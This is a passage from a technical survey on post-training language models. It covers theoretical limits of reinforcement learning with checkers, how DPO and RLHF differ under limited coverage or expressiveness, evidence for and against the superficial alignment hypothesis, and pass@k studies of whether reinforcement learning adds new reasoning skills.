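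To reduce the error over all prompts, the model also has to learn the ones it rarely gets right. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu define the likelihood quantile $Q(\varepsilon)$ to measure how rarely the base model answers these prompts correctly. If $Q(0.1) = 0.02$, its chance of answering correctly is at most about 2% on the worst tenth of prompts. The number of answers the checker has to judge grows as $1/Q(\varepsilon)$, up to a limit of $k^n$ for $k$ possible tokens and an answer of $n$ tokens. At that limit, random guessing works just as well. For an answer of 20 tokens, the limit is about a million with two possible tokens and about $10^{94}$ with a vocabulary of 50,000.

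They also prove that no other learner with the same base model and checker can do much better in the worst case. Better pretraining doesn't remove the problem, because for any pretraining method with too few examples to reach error $\varepsilon$ directly, $Q(\varepsilon)$ is no better than guessing on some tasks. With somewhat more examples, ordinary pretraining reaches an error of about $\varepsilon$ by itself, so reinforcement learning can add little to average accuracy.

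Rewarding each correct step avoids an exponential search. The model tries tokens at each position until the checker accepts one, so the worst-case number of checks grows with $nk$ instead of $k^n$. This help comes from outside the model, since a checker that recognises every correct beginning contains enough information to spell out the answer before any weights change. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu assume that such a checker exists and leave open how to learn one. A learned reward model that scores only complete answers would not avoid the exponential search, because the language model would still have to find an answer that scores well.

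The synthetic experiment fits the theory. The prompts formed 32 groups, each with a correct answer 128 tokens long, and in four groups the base model gave that answer a probability below $10^{-12}$. Training drew about four million samples, or roughly 128,000 per group. Rewarding complete answers did not improve results in any of the four groups, while step-by-step rewards raised their average probability of success.

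They also tested the base and post-trained versions of Qwen3-8B, an openly available language model, on 500 mathematics problems. Each version failed all 64 attempts at some of the problems. This is weak evidence of a barrier, because a model that solves a problem 4% of the time would still fail all 64 attempts about 7% of the time.

The lower bounds also describe the worst case. All prompts share the same weights, so training on easy prompts can make the right answers to harder ones more likely before the model has sampled those answers. Experiments on whether fine-tuning adds skills give more direct evidence of how often this happens than the bounds do.

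### Comparing the model's own answers or supplied texts

The barrier theorems concern a checker, but learning from comparisons between sampled answers also depends on coverage. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, study a learner that receives only pairs of answers drawn from the base model. In the worst case, the learner's error shrinks no faster than $\sqrt{C/m}$, where $m$ is the number of pairs. The constant $C$ is large when the base model's answers seldom differ in the features that matter, and it can grow exponentially with the distance between the base model and the target.

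The learner can do better by working in rounds and drawing each new batch of pairs from the latest version of the model. As the model improves, good answers appear more often and the comparisons become more informative. Kim and colleagues prove that the number of pairs needed to bring the error down to $\varepsilon$ then grows with $C\log(1/\varepsilon)$ instead of $C/\varepsilon^2$. For an error of 0.01, that replaces a factor of 10,000 with one of about 5. However, each batch must still be larger than a threshold that depends on coverage, so a model that never samples a useful difference cannot improve this way.

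If the answers come from another source, such as when a person or a stronger model writes one of them, that source's coverage replaces the base model's in the lower bound. In the 20-token example, someone who writes out the right answer removes the need for 727,000 samples. Most of the new information is then in the answer's text, because an answer with probability $2^{-20}$ under the base model carries 20 bits relative to that model, while a choice between two answers carries at most one.

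*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) describes a common compromise, in which developers generate a batch of pairs with the current model before training and mix it with an existing dataset. The existing answers tend to be ones the model would seldom write. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) compared the two kinds of answer on 2,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset. Every starting model tended to give its own answers a higher probability than the dataset's. But an answer can be improbable just because of its wording, so a low probability doesn't show that the answer contains a new skill.

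The source of a rare behaviour affects how much credit the preferences deserve. If a model learns the behaviour from comparisons among its own samples, the people who judged them selected something it could already do. If the behaviour first appeared in a text supplied from outside the model, the comparisons worked partly as demonstrations.

### Direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization (DPO) makes this difference visible because it trains directly on the probabilities of the compared answers. It relies on the reweighting formula, which makes an answer's reward equal to $\beta\log\frac{q(y)}{p_0(y)}$ plus a constant that cancels when people compare two answers to the same prompt. The loss for a preferred answer $y^+$ and a rejected answer $y^-$ is

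$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{q(y^+)}{p_0(y^+)} - \beta\log\frac{q(y^-)}{p_0(y^-)}\right)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function.

When both answers in a preference pair are the model's own samples, the loss mostly adjusts the relative odds of answers the model already produces. The right 20-token answer probably won't appear in any of the pairs. Its probability can then change only as a side effect of changes to shared weights.

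When a person supplies the right answer, that answer appears directly in the loss. Suppose people prefer it to the model's usual answers 80% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, its reward is then higher by $\ln 4$, or 1.39. With $\beta = 0.1$, this equals $13.9\beta$, so in the ideal case a moderate preference is enough to make a one-in-a-million answer as common as all the others together.

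Real training may not reach that point, because the loss depends only on the ratio between the two answers' probabilities. Halving the preferred answer's probability while cutting the rejected one's to an eighth improves the loss exactly as much as quadrupling the preferred answer's probability and leaving the rejected one's unchanged. The supplied answer can therefore become more likely than the rejected one while becoming even rarer.

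If DPO lowers the probability of both answers in a pair, other answers must become more likely. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three answers, of which the base model produces only the first two. DPO could reduce the probability of both by a tenth without changing its loss on that pair. The third answer would then appear 10% of the time, although nobody has judged it. The true KL penalty for this policy is infinite, but DPO's loss doesn't reflect this because it is computed only on the pairs in the data.

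The standard alternative to DPO, two-stage reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), fits a reward model to the comparisons and then trains the policy on its scores. RLHF samples fresh answers during training, so it can penalise departures from the base model wherever they occur. Song and colleagues prove that DPO needs a base model that covers every policy training might return. For RLHF with a bounded reward model, the base model only has to cover policies within a limited KL distance of it.

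They also tested a hybrid that adds a KL penalty on fresh samples to DPO and needs no additional preferences. On a summarisation task with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, the hybrid reduced the KL divergence from 69 to 49. GPT-4 preferred the hybrid's summaries to the reference summaries 51% of the time, compared with 44% for DPO.

Shifting probability to answers outside the data can also help. In another example by Song and colleagues, three equally likely answers have the features (1, 0), (½, ½) and (0, 1). Suppose the data compare only answers 1 and 2, people prefer answer 2 in 75% of cases, and $\beta = 1$. DPO makes answer 2 three times as likely as answer 1. Answer 3 is twice as far from answer 1 in the same direction, so it becomes nine times as likely as answer 1. The final probabilities are about 8%, 23% and 69%, so both answers in the data have become less likely and the most likely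 answer is one that nobody compared. Answer 3 is the best choice if the person's reward is linear in these features, but if she dislikes it for a reason the features omit, DPO has made a bad answer the most likely one.

### When the policy cannot express the reward

The derivation of DPO assumes that the model can produce any distribution over answers, which no real network can. Gopalan and colleagues give an example with three answers in which DPO lowers the average reward. They point out that their base model gives each answer a probability of one third. Coverage is therefore as good as it can be, and the failure comes entirely from the policy having only one adjustable parameter and from the mix of comparisons.

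In the same situation, RLHF with an accurate reward model would not reduce the average reward, because it selects changes to the policy that earn more reward. DPO instead selects the available policy that best explains the comparisons. *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (2025) notes that these two criteria can lead to different policies for a wider class of methods. When the best policy is unavailable, the one that fits the preferences best may not be the closest to it.

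*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) shows which method does better with unlimited data and perfect optimisation.

| | Reward model can express the true reward | Reward model cannot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Policy can express the optimum** | Both methods reach the optimum | DPO does at least as well |
| **Policy cannot** | RLHF does at least as well | Either can win |

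Shi and colleagues construct a case in which the policy is too limited and DPO falls short of RLHF, even with new comparison pairs collected by a sampling method designed to match RLHF's objective.

The policy is more likely than the reward model to be the weak part. A reward model only has to score a finished answer, but a policy has to choose each token according to how well the rest of the answer is likely to go. In the 20-token example, the policy has to get 20 such choices right to produce an answer that the reward model only has to recognise.

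Their experiments with GPT-2 Large, a small language model from 2019, matched the theory. RLHF performed better than a version of DPO that collected fresh comparisons when they froze the first half of the policy's layers and used an accurate reward model. DPO performed better when they trained the whole policy but restricted the reward model.

Gopalan and colleagues propose a correction called AuxDPO. During training, it gives each answer in the data an extra number that can absorb the part of the answer's reward that the policy cannot express. A constraint prevents these numbers from absorbing anything that should change the policy. In the three-answer example, the fit then raises the probability of answer 2, the best one, whatever the mix of comparisons, as long as the compared pairs connect all three answers.

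AuxDPO also did better in practice. Gopalan and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. Accuracy rose from 25% to 27% with DPO and to 39% with AuxDPO. The extra numbers are not used to write answers after training. They help the policy move in the best direction available to it, but a goal that needs a different direction still requires training more of the network.

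## The superficial alignment hypothesis

The limits on what training can change would matter little if language models learned almost everything they need in pretraining. A small amount of feedback might then be enough to bring out the right behaviour. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed a strong version of this idea, the superficial alignment hypothesis. It holds that nearly everything a model knows and can do comes from pretraining, and that alignment teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used" in conversations with people. They reasoned that a rather small set of examples should therefore be enough to tune a good base model.

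### A thousand examples

To test this, Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMa, a base model with 65 billion parameters, on 1,000 prompts with good answers. They took 750 of these from online forums and how-to articles, wrote 200 themselves, and took 50 from an existing collection of tasks. They used no preference data and no reinforcement learning.

Crowd workers then compared the answers of the new model, LIMA, with those of five other systems on 300 prompts. For each pair, they chose the better answer or said that neither was significantly better. They preferred LIMA to DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with human feedback, in 44% of comparisons and preferred DaVinci003 in 35%. Against GPT-4, then the strongest model available, LIMA won 18% of comparisons and lost 57%. The paper's summary reports that LIMA's answers were equivalent to or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases, which includes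 the 25% with no clear winner.

Two smaller experiments also seemed to support the hypothesis. When Zhou and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on up to 16 times as many forum answers, ChatGPT did not rate the model's answers as more helpful. When they added 30 conversations to LIMA's training data, the share of excellent replies in live conversations rose from 45% to 76%. They concluded that the model had learned to converse in pretraining and that a few examples were enough to bring out the ability.

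However, Zhou and colleagues ran no standard tests of mathematics, coding or factual knowledge. *MetaAI*, a critique on an internet forum, objects to this and to the counting of ties. It also points out that they tested LIMA, but not the other systems, on 30 sensitive prompts. LIMA responded safely to 80% of them. Some commenters replied that human judgement is often more informative than benchmarks, and that benchmarks such as MMLU measure capability instead of alignment. But the hypothesis is about where capabilities come from, so a test of it needs to measure them.

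### A prompt instead of training

*The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) introduces URIAL, a method that prompts a base model without changing its weights. The prompt puts general instructions and three carefully styled example answers before the user's question, 1,011 tokens in all. GPT-4 and ChatGPT scored the models' answers from 1 to 5. Mistral 7B averaged 4.63 with this prompt, while its official fine-tuned version averaged 4.44. Llama 2 7B, a weaker base model, averaged 4.33 with the prompt, below the 4.47 of its official chat version.

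To see what fine-tuning had changed, Lin and colleagues also had the chat version of Llama 2 7B write answers and checked which token the base model would have chosen at each position. The chat model's token was the base model's first choice at 77.7% of positions and among its top three at 92.2%. Many of the differences were in words such as "Thank" and "However".

These percentages make the two models look more alike than they are, because at each point the base model was continuing text that the chat model had written. Counting tokens also gives "However" the same weight as the last digit of a sum. Lin and colleagues warn that mathematics, coding and interactive agents may still need fine-tuning. *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (2024) later tested URIAL on more models. URIAL matched the official fine-tuned versions on the first turn of a conversation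 for only two base models, both of which Lin and colleagues had used. It did much worse on the second turn.

LIMA and URIAL are now mainly of historical interest, because their models are far weaker than current ones. But people still cite them for the hypothesis, often as if they showed the same thing.

### Little data, few parameters or no change to the weights

*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three arguments that adaptation is superficial: that it needs little data, that it needs few new parameters, and that it needs no change to the weights. An experiment can support one of these arguments while requiring a lot of something else.

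| What is small | Example | What is not small |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Data | LIMA: 1,000 examples | Training could change all 65 billion weights |
| Trained parameters | 13 numbers, or 26 bytes | About 90,000 graded attempts at 7,500 problems |
| Change to the weights | URIAL: none | People had to design the prompt, and the model reads it with every question |

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) give the second example in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*. They started with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which already follows instructions, and trained 13 numbers that control a fixed set of changes to its weights. They used reinforcement learning on GSM8K, a dataset of school mathematics word problems, making three passes through the data with four attempts at each problem per pass. Accuracy rose from 76% to 91%. The gain may be smaller, because the paper also lists a score of 88.2%, taken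 from earlier work, for the model before this training.

Training few parameters therefore does not imply using little data, or vice versa. When Morris and colleagues trained the same 13 parameters to imitate worked solutions, accuracy reached only 83%, and imitation worked best with at least a million trained parameters. Success with a small dataset also does not mean that a prompt would work as well. LIMA's examples contain about 750,000 tokens and would not have fitted in a prompt, since its training cut off any text after 2,048 tokens.

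The argument about parameters is that a small weight update is enough without a special prompt. A frozen model's success with a prompt does not guarantee this. For example, a frozen model can answer questions about a long manual if the manual is in its prompt, but an update of thirteen 16-bit numbers could not store the manual's contents, because it holds only 208 bits, enough for 26 characters of plain text. The prompt would also contain a lot of data, so success without weight changes does not imply that little data is enough.

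### More examples keep improving reasoning

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, tested the argument about data on tasks with objective scores. They fine-tuned base models from three families on up to 10,000 examples of mathematics, coding, instruction following or questions that take several steps to answer. In each case the score $P$ roughly followed a power law in the number of examples $D$:

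$$P = a\,D^{1/b}$$

For Llama 3 8B on GSM8K, the fit has $a = 19.47$ and $b = 7.66$, which gives a score of about 36% after 100 examples, 48% after 1,000 and 62% after the full 7,500. Each tenfold increase in data multiplies the score by about 1.35. For coding, $b$ is 23.43 and the multiplier is only about 1.10. The power law can't continue indefinitely, since the mathematics curve would pass 100% at about 280,000 examples.

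To find out what the extra examples taught, Raghavendra and colleagues had GPT-4o classify the models' mistakes. Formatting errors fell quickly and levelled off after about 100 examples, as the hypothesis predicts, but reasoning errors kept falling.

They also trained one copy of Llama 3 8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 mathematics examples. The LIMA copy solved 14.7% of the GSM8K test problems and the mathematics copy solved 46.5%. But when GPT-4o compared their answers, using the instructions from the LIMA study, it preferred the LIMA copy 84.4% of the time and the mathematics copy 0.24% of the time. This weakens the evidence from LIMA, which relied on such comparisons. It also shows a risk of preference feedback, since a model trained on these judgements would learn to write in the style of the less accurate copy.

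In another experiment, on new knowledge, Raghavendra and colleagues collected 100 news events from after the base model's training data ended. For each event they wrote a direct question and a second question that required one more step, such as naming the father of the year's most streamed singer. They gave the news to the base model and to a copy they had fine-tuned on multi-step questions about older facts.

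| How the model got the news | Base model, two-step questions | Fine-tuned copy, two-step questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Further training on the events | 37% | 55% |
| The relevant event in the prompt | 34% | 71% |

The earlier fine-tuning contained none of the news, so it must have improved the model's use of new information. The copy still made up details about some events. The news came from the added training or the prompt, so the experiment shows that a model can acquire facts after pretraining. All the training was supervised, so the result is not evidence that preference feedback could supply those facts.

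Steady improvement with more examples refutes the claim that a small set of examples brings a model close to its best performance on every task. It does not show whether the extra examples taught new reasoning or made existing reasoning more reliable, since accuracy can rise with more data in either case, as *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) notes. *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (2026) finds a similar split between format and reasoning in a 1-billion-parameter model, which learned the format from minimal supervised training and improved its reasoning through reinforcement learning.

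### Retraining only the output layer

Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, defined "superficial" by which part of the model has to change. The last layer of a language model turns its final internal state $h$ into a score for every possible next token, using a matrix $W$:

$$\text{scores} = W h$$

Each score is a weighted sum of the numbers in $h$. Chen and colleagues froze everything that produces $h$ and trained a correction, added to $W$, to make the base model's next-token probabilities match those of the official chat version. Whatever the base model gained from this counts as superficial knowledge. The test resembles fitting new weights to a control agent's frozen features. If the chat version's scores lay in the span of the base model's features, the correction could reproduce them exactly.

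The table shows results for Llama 2 7B. The harmful answers are responses to harmful requests, and the last column gives the share of answers to factual questions that were both true and informative.

| Version | Mathematics (GSM8K) | Harmful answers | True and informative |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base model | 3.7% | 66% | 34% |
| With the URIAL prompt | 4.9% | 7% | 41% |
| Fine-tuned on LIMA's examples | 5.8% | 84% | 42% |
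| With a new output layer | 14.0% | 0% | 66% |
| Official chat version | 23.0% | 0% | 68% |

Retraining the output layer alone removed the harmful answers but recovered only about half of the improvement in mathematics. The result was similar for the 13-billion-parameter model, with 6.6% for the base model, 22.6% with a new output layer and 32.4% for the chat version. In one example, the model with the new output layer set out a shopping problem correctly, then added 204, 160 and 330 and got 894. The chat version got the correct total, 694. The two totals differ by only one digit, so a count of matching tokens would barely reflect the error.

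The choice of method also strongly affected safety. The URIAL prompt, which includes an example of declining a harmful request, nearly eliminated harmful answers. Fine-tuning on LIMA's 1,000 examples, only 13 of which concerned safety, made harmful answers more common than in the base model. Someone who tested only LIMA might have concluded that the base model needed extensive training to become safe.

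Chen and colleagues conclude that alignment is largely but not entirely superficial. Their definition of superficial is narrow because it excludes any fact or skill that requires even a small change in an earlier layer, yet it allows very large changes to the output layer. In Llama 2 7B, the output layer has about 131 million weights, ten million times as many as the 13 numbers that Morris and colleagues trained.

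### Task complexity

Vergara-Browne and colleagues propose a measure that puts data, parameters and prompts on the same scale. They ask how long a computer program has to be to reach a given score on a task. A task consists of possible inputs and outputs, a probability for each input and a function that scores each output. For school mathematics, the inputs are problems and the score is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The complexity of task $T$ at score $\delta$ is the length of the shortest program $P$ whose average score is at least $\delta$:

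$$C(T_\delta) = \min_P \left\{\mathrm{len}(P) : \mathrm{score}_T(P) \ge \delta\right\}$$

The program must contain everything it uses. A program that solves 90% of mathematics problems from scratch would presumably be very long, because it would have to understand ordinary language. If the program can also read the weights $\theta$ of a pretrained model, it may be much shorter. The length of the shortest such program is the conditional complexity, $C(T_\delta \mid \theta)$. The difference between the two lengths measures how much information the model contains about the task:

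$$I(T_\delta;\theta) = C(T_\delta) - C(T_\delta \mid \theta)$$

In these terms, the superficial alignment hypothesis is that many useful tasks are complex on their own but need only a short program once a pretrained model is available. Vergara-Browne and colleagues see no principled way to decide how short the program must be or how high it must score, so they study the trade-off between length and score.

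### Measuring the length of a program

No algorithm can compute these shortest lengths in general. Vergara-Browne and colleagues therefore write many programs, measure their lengths and scores, and keep those that no other program beats on both. Each length is an upper bound on the shortest length, since a shorter program might exist.

Their programs are Python scripts with any attached data. They do not count the model, the Python language or its standard machine-learning libraries. There are three main types:

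- a program with a stored prompt, which it places before each question;
- a program with stored training examples, which fine-tunes the model on them before answering;
- a program with stored adapter weights, which it adds to the model.

Adapter weights usually take 16 bits each, although one method learns to use fewer. The programs store text compressed with the language model itself. A piece of text $y$ then takes about $-\log_2 p_\theta(y)$ bits, where $p_\theta(y)$ is the probability that the model assigns to it, so text that is already likely under the model takes few bits to store.

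Vergara-Browne and colleagues measure only the length of the finished program, not the data or computing time used to find it. A program with a few trained weights therefore counts as short even if training them took hundreds of thousands of worked solutions.

### How short the programs are

The experiments used the base versions of SmolLM3 (3 billion parameters) and Olmo3 (7 and 32 billion). Without adaptation, these models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of GSM8K problems. A program of 4,358 bits raised Olmo3-32B's accuracy to 72.2%. On English-to-French translation, a program of 3,992 bits raised Olmo3-7B's score from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations.

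Much of the 4,358-bit program is ordinary code. The script alone takes 3,704 bits if the program uses a prompt and 2,832 bits if it trains the model on examples. Scripts for adapters are longer than the whole program. That leaves at most about 1,500 bits for the prompt or examples that adapt the model to mathematics.

Further gains required much longer programs. Olmo3-32B reached 78.4% with a program of about 1.2 million bits, the size of a typical image file. That program was about 275 times as long as one that scored six points lower, and even the longest programs hardly improved on it. Prompts gave the best results among the shortest programs, stored examples among those of medium length, and adapters among the longest.

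Vergara-Browne and colleagues also compared training stages. With random weights, no program they tried got Olmo3-7B above 1.1% on GSM8K. After pretraining, the best result was 67.6%, with a program of about 5 million bits (0.6 megabytes). Pretrained SmolLM3 needed a program of about 50 billion bits (6.2 gigabytes) to reach its best score of 58.4%. After the developers' own post-training, SmolLM3 reached 82.8%. Programs longer than about 10,000 bits made little difference for either post-trained model.

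The 6.2-gigabyte figure is probably far too high. It is about the space needed for all 3 billion of SmolLM3's weights at 16 bits each, whereas the compressed training data take only about 30 million bits. A program that stored the data and repeated the training run should produce nearly the same model while being more than a thousand times shorter. The comparison does show that the methods in the study reached strong performance with much shorter programs after post-training.

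Post-training may have added a lot of information despite this drop in length. SmolLM3's post-training used about 150 gigabytes of text, and its effects are in the weights, which the programs can read without becoming longer. The text also included examples of the type used in the instruction-following test and synthetic questions based on GSM8K's training problems. Vergara-Browne and colleagues acknowledge that this could partly explain the drop, and ran two more tasks to examine it.

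### Replies to the critics

Vergara-Browne and colleagues answer Raghavendra and colleagues by making the score part of the definition. A short program may come close to the best performance even if the last few points require much more information, so continued improvement with more examples is compatible with the hypothesis. This reply is reasonable, but it makes the hypothesis hard to refute, because without a limit on program length or a minimum score, almost any result could count as superficial.

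They reply to Chen and colleagues that retraining the output layer is a poor way to find short programs. When they tried it on Olmo3-7B, it produced long programs with low accuracy. They see no reason why knowledge should count as superficial only if a linear layer can extract it. This seems right for language models in general. But many of the control agents discussed earlier have only a linear readout of frozen features, so the relevant test for them is whether a linear layer can extract the knowledge.

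Vergara-Browne and colleagues acknowledge that the new definition also has limits. The program lengths they report are only upper bounds. They also cannot estimate how long a program would have to be without a pretrained model, so they cannot measure $I(T_\delta;\theta)$ or verify directly that the tasks are complex. Their results show that short adaptations exist for some tasks at some scores, but not how much of a model's ability came from pretraining.

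### Can comparisons find a short program?

A few preference judgements may not be enough to adapt a model, even if it needs only a few hundred bytes of adaptation, because a short program can be hard to find.

If a user can only choose the better of two answers, each comparison provides at most one bit. After $n$ comparisons there are at most $2^n$ possible records of her choices, even if each comparison depends on her earlier choices. A training method that always produces the same program from the same record can therefore produce at most $2^n$ programs. There are $2^{4358}$ strings of 4,358 bits, so a method that could select any one of them would need at least 4,358 comparisons.

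Inconsistent answers provide less. If the user picks the better answer 73% of the time, as in the earlier Bradley–Terry example, each choice provides at most

$$1 + 0.73\log_2 0.73 + 0.27\log_2 0.27 \approx 0.16 \text{ bits}$$

She would then need at least 27,000 comparisons or so to select an arbitrary program of this length.

This is a worst case, and real tasks should be easier. If the code is already written, the user only has to choose the prompt or examples, which take up 1,500 bits or fewer. Many different prompts may work equally well. If one candidate in a million reaches the desired score, 20 perfectly informative comparisons could in principle find one. The limit also covers only the information in the user's choices, not in any answers that other people write for her to compare.

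Short programs do make learning easier in one way, because there are fewer candidates to choose from. At most $2^k$ predictors can have a description of $k$ bits or less (*Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, 2026). If every comparison ruled out half of the remaining candidates, about $k$ comparisons would find the right one. But people compare two answers to one prompt, and most such pairs would not divide the candidates evenly. Morris and colleagues chose a 208-bit update using about 90,000 attempts, each graded right or wrong. That feedback could have contained up to 90,000 bits, more than 400 times the size of the update.

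Training on comparisons sometimes fails to find the program. In the four-room example, two bits are enough to describe a successful policy, one for the sign of each weight, but training on comparisons in the wrong proportions led the agent to a bad room, no matter how many comparisons were used. A judge with the wrong priorities causes a similar problem. In the experiment by Raghavendra and colleagues, GPT-4o's preferences would have favoured the copy that was worse at mathematics, whether or not a short program for mathematics existed.

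If the user can describe what she wants, she may not need comparisons. In plain text, 1,500 bits is fewer than 200 characters, which she could type in a minute. Someone who can recognise good behaviour but cannot put it into words doesn't have this option, and that is one of the main reasons for using preference feedback.

Task complexity also leaves out the problem of learning what the user wants, because the scoring function is part of the task. The school mathematics and translation tests measure skills, not how a user wants those skills applied. A model that translates well into French could produce a literal version or a freer one, and a short program that improves its BLEU score does not identify which the user would prefer. The instruction-following test comes closer to measuring goals, since its prompts contain requests such as "do not use commas". But those requests are given explicitly,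 whereas a learner that receives only comparisons has to infer them.

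## Skills and knowledge that fine-tuning adds

A small adaptation can bring out abilities that a base model already has. Researchers disagree about whether further training can also add abilities, and most of the argument concerns reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In this method, a program checks each answer the model gives, for instance against the known solution to a mathematics problem, and training makes answers that pass more likely. Some researchers think this only makes existing abilities more reliable, while others think it can create new ones. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) calls the debate "fundamental and unresolved".

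### Counting successes over many attempts

The usual test is pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts at a problem succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

Researchers measure how often a model solves a problem within a given number of attempts, average this over many problems, and compare the results before and after training. If the trained model does better with one attempt but the base model does as well when both get a hundred, training has probably just made existing solutions more common.

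With enough attempts per problem, the base model can even overtake the trained model. Suppose the base model solves each of two problems 10% of the time, and the trained model always solves one and never solves the other. With one attempt per problem, the trained model scores 50% and the base model 10%. With 64 attempts, the trained model still scores 50%, but the base model scores almost 100%.

When $k$ is large, lucky guesses can distort the results. Every answer in AIME, an American mathematics competition, is a whole number from 0 to 999. A model that guessed at random would get 23% of the problems right within 256 attempts and 63% within 1,000. Programming problems are safer, because a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck. A run of failures also does not show that the model cannot solve a problem.

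### Base models that catch up

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared several families of models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models solved more problems when allowed only a few attempts at each, but their starting models usually solved more when allowed tens or hundreds. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters led its trained version by about 9 points at 128 attempts. In one training run, single-attempt accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts fell.

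To check for lucky guesses, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems each model had solved. On GSM8K, the set of school mathematics problems, the base model produced sound reasoning at least once for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23. The samples are small, but they suggest that guessing does not explain the base model's success.

On AIME 2024, the base model could solve nearly every problem that the trained model solved. Yue and colleagues also found that the base model assigned fairly high probabilities to the tokens in the trained model's solutions. This evidence is weaker because it covers only two problems and because an average over tokens does not show how often the base model would reach a correct solution by itself.

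Distillation, which trains a model on solutions written by a stronger one, gave a different result. The distilled model that Yue and colleagues tested clearly outperformed its base model even at large $k$. Its training data contained solutions from outside the model, whereas reinforcement learning used only the model's own attempts.

Later experiments have found the same crossover. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), reinforcement learning raised the single-attempt accuracy of Qwen3-14B by 2.1 points but lowered pass@64 from 66.7% to 63.3%. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) looked at 29 GSM8K problems that a small model answered correctly only after training. The base model solved all 29 when sampled 64 times on each.

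None of this establishes a limit on what trained systems can do. By late 2026, AI had proved major open conjectures in mathematics, but those proofs don't show which stage of training supplied the ability, so they don't settle this dispute either. Yue and colleagues presented their result as a limit of the methods then in use, and suggested that better exploration, more training or repeated interaction with an environment might overcome it.

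### Agents, curricula and longer training

In *KARL* (2026), Databricks AI Research tested an agent, built on the openly available model GLM 4.5 Air, that searches large document collections. One version practised writing biomedical reports, which were scored on the expected facts they contained. Three rounds of training raised its average score from 66 to 85. On average, the best of two attempts by the trained agent scored higher than the best of sixteen by the starting model.

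This is a large gain, but sixteen attempts is few for this test, since some of the base models Yue and colleagues tested needed hundreds to catch up. Average scores also don't show whether any particular question was beyond the starting model's ability.

Another version of the agent provides more direct evidence. The researchers trained it without the questions that the starting model had failed in all 16 attempts. The agent then solved at least 37% of those questions at least once. Some of these successes could be due to chance, because a model with a 4% chance of solving a question would fail 16 attempts in a row about half the time. Testing the starting model again on the same questions would show how many.

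Training also made the agent better at summarising its own search history when the history became too long. When the starting model searched using the trained agent's summaries instead of its own, accuracy rose from 44% to 54%.

*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) found that a trained tool-using agent's lead over its base model grew as both were given more attempts. The paper attributes the gain to the agent shifting towards strategies the base model already had, mainly in how it used the information it found. Changing how often an agent uses its existing strategies can therefore let it solve new problems.

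Another approach is to help the model with problems from which ordinary training learns nothing. Many of these experiments use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several attempts at each problem and compares each attempt's reward $r_i$ with the group's average:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma_r}$$

Here $\sigma_r$ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards, with a tiny constant added in practice to avoid dividing by zero. Training makes attempts with a positive $A_i$ more likely and those with a negative $A_i$ less likely. If one of eight attempts succeeds, its $A_i$ is 2.65 and each failure's is −0.38. If all eight fail, every $A_i$ is zero and the model learns nothing about that problem from the reward.

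Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) addressed this in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* by using a small number of solutions from a teacher. In each round, they found which problems the model could solve within 256 attempts, fine-tuned it on the teacher's solutions to 20 problems that it solved rarely or never, and then applied ordinary reinforcement learning. They repeated the process three times.

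Reinforcement learning with the teacher raised average pass@256 by 9.8 points over the base models, across five models and three sets of mathematics problems. Without the teacher, it lowered the average by 0.5 points. The base models had failed 538 problems in all 256 attempts, and the curriculum made 226 of these solvable. Another 38 problems that the base models could solve became unsolvable within 256 attempts.

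Without the teacher, the average change was small, but results varied widely between models. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised Qwen3-8B's pass@256 on AIME 2025 from 12% to 37%, but lowered Llama 3.1 8B's pass@256 on MATH500, another set of problems, from 74% to 55%. The AIME figures call for some caution because random guessing alone would reach about 23%. MATH500 answers are harder to guess, and the curriculum raised the Llama model's score on that set to 88%. The method included the teacher's solutions, so the reward alone does not account for these gains.

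Longer training may also add skills. ProRL, a 2025 paper by Liu, Diao and colleagues, argues that prolonged reinforcement learning expands the range of problems a model can solve. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* supports a modest version of this claim. In its experiments, short training mainly made the format of the model's output more reliable, while sustained training also produced a smaller but real gain in reasoning.

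### Learning to combine skills

The dispute is hard to settle with ordinary benchmarks because outside researchers rarely know what a model learned in pretraining. Several groups have therefore built artificial tasks in which they control what the model learns beforehand.

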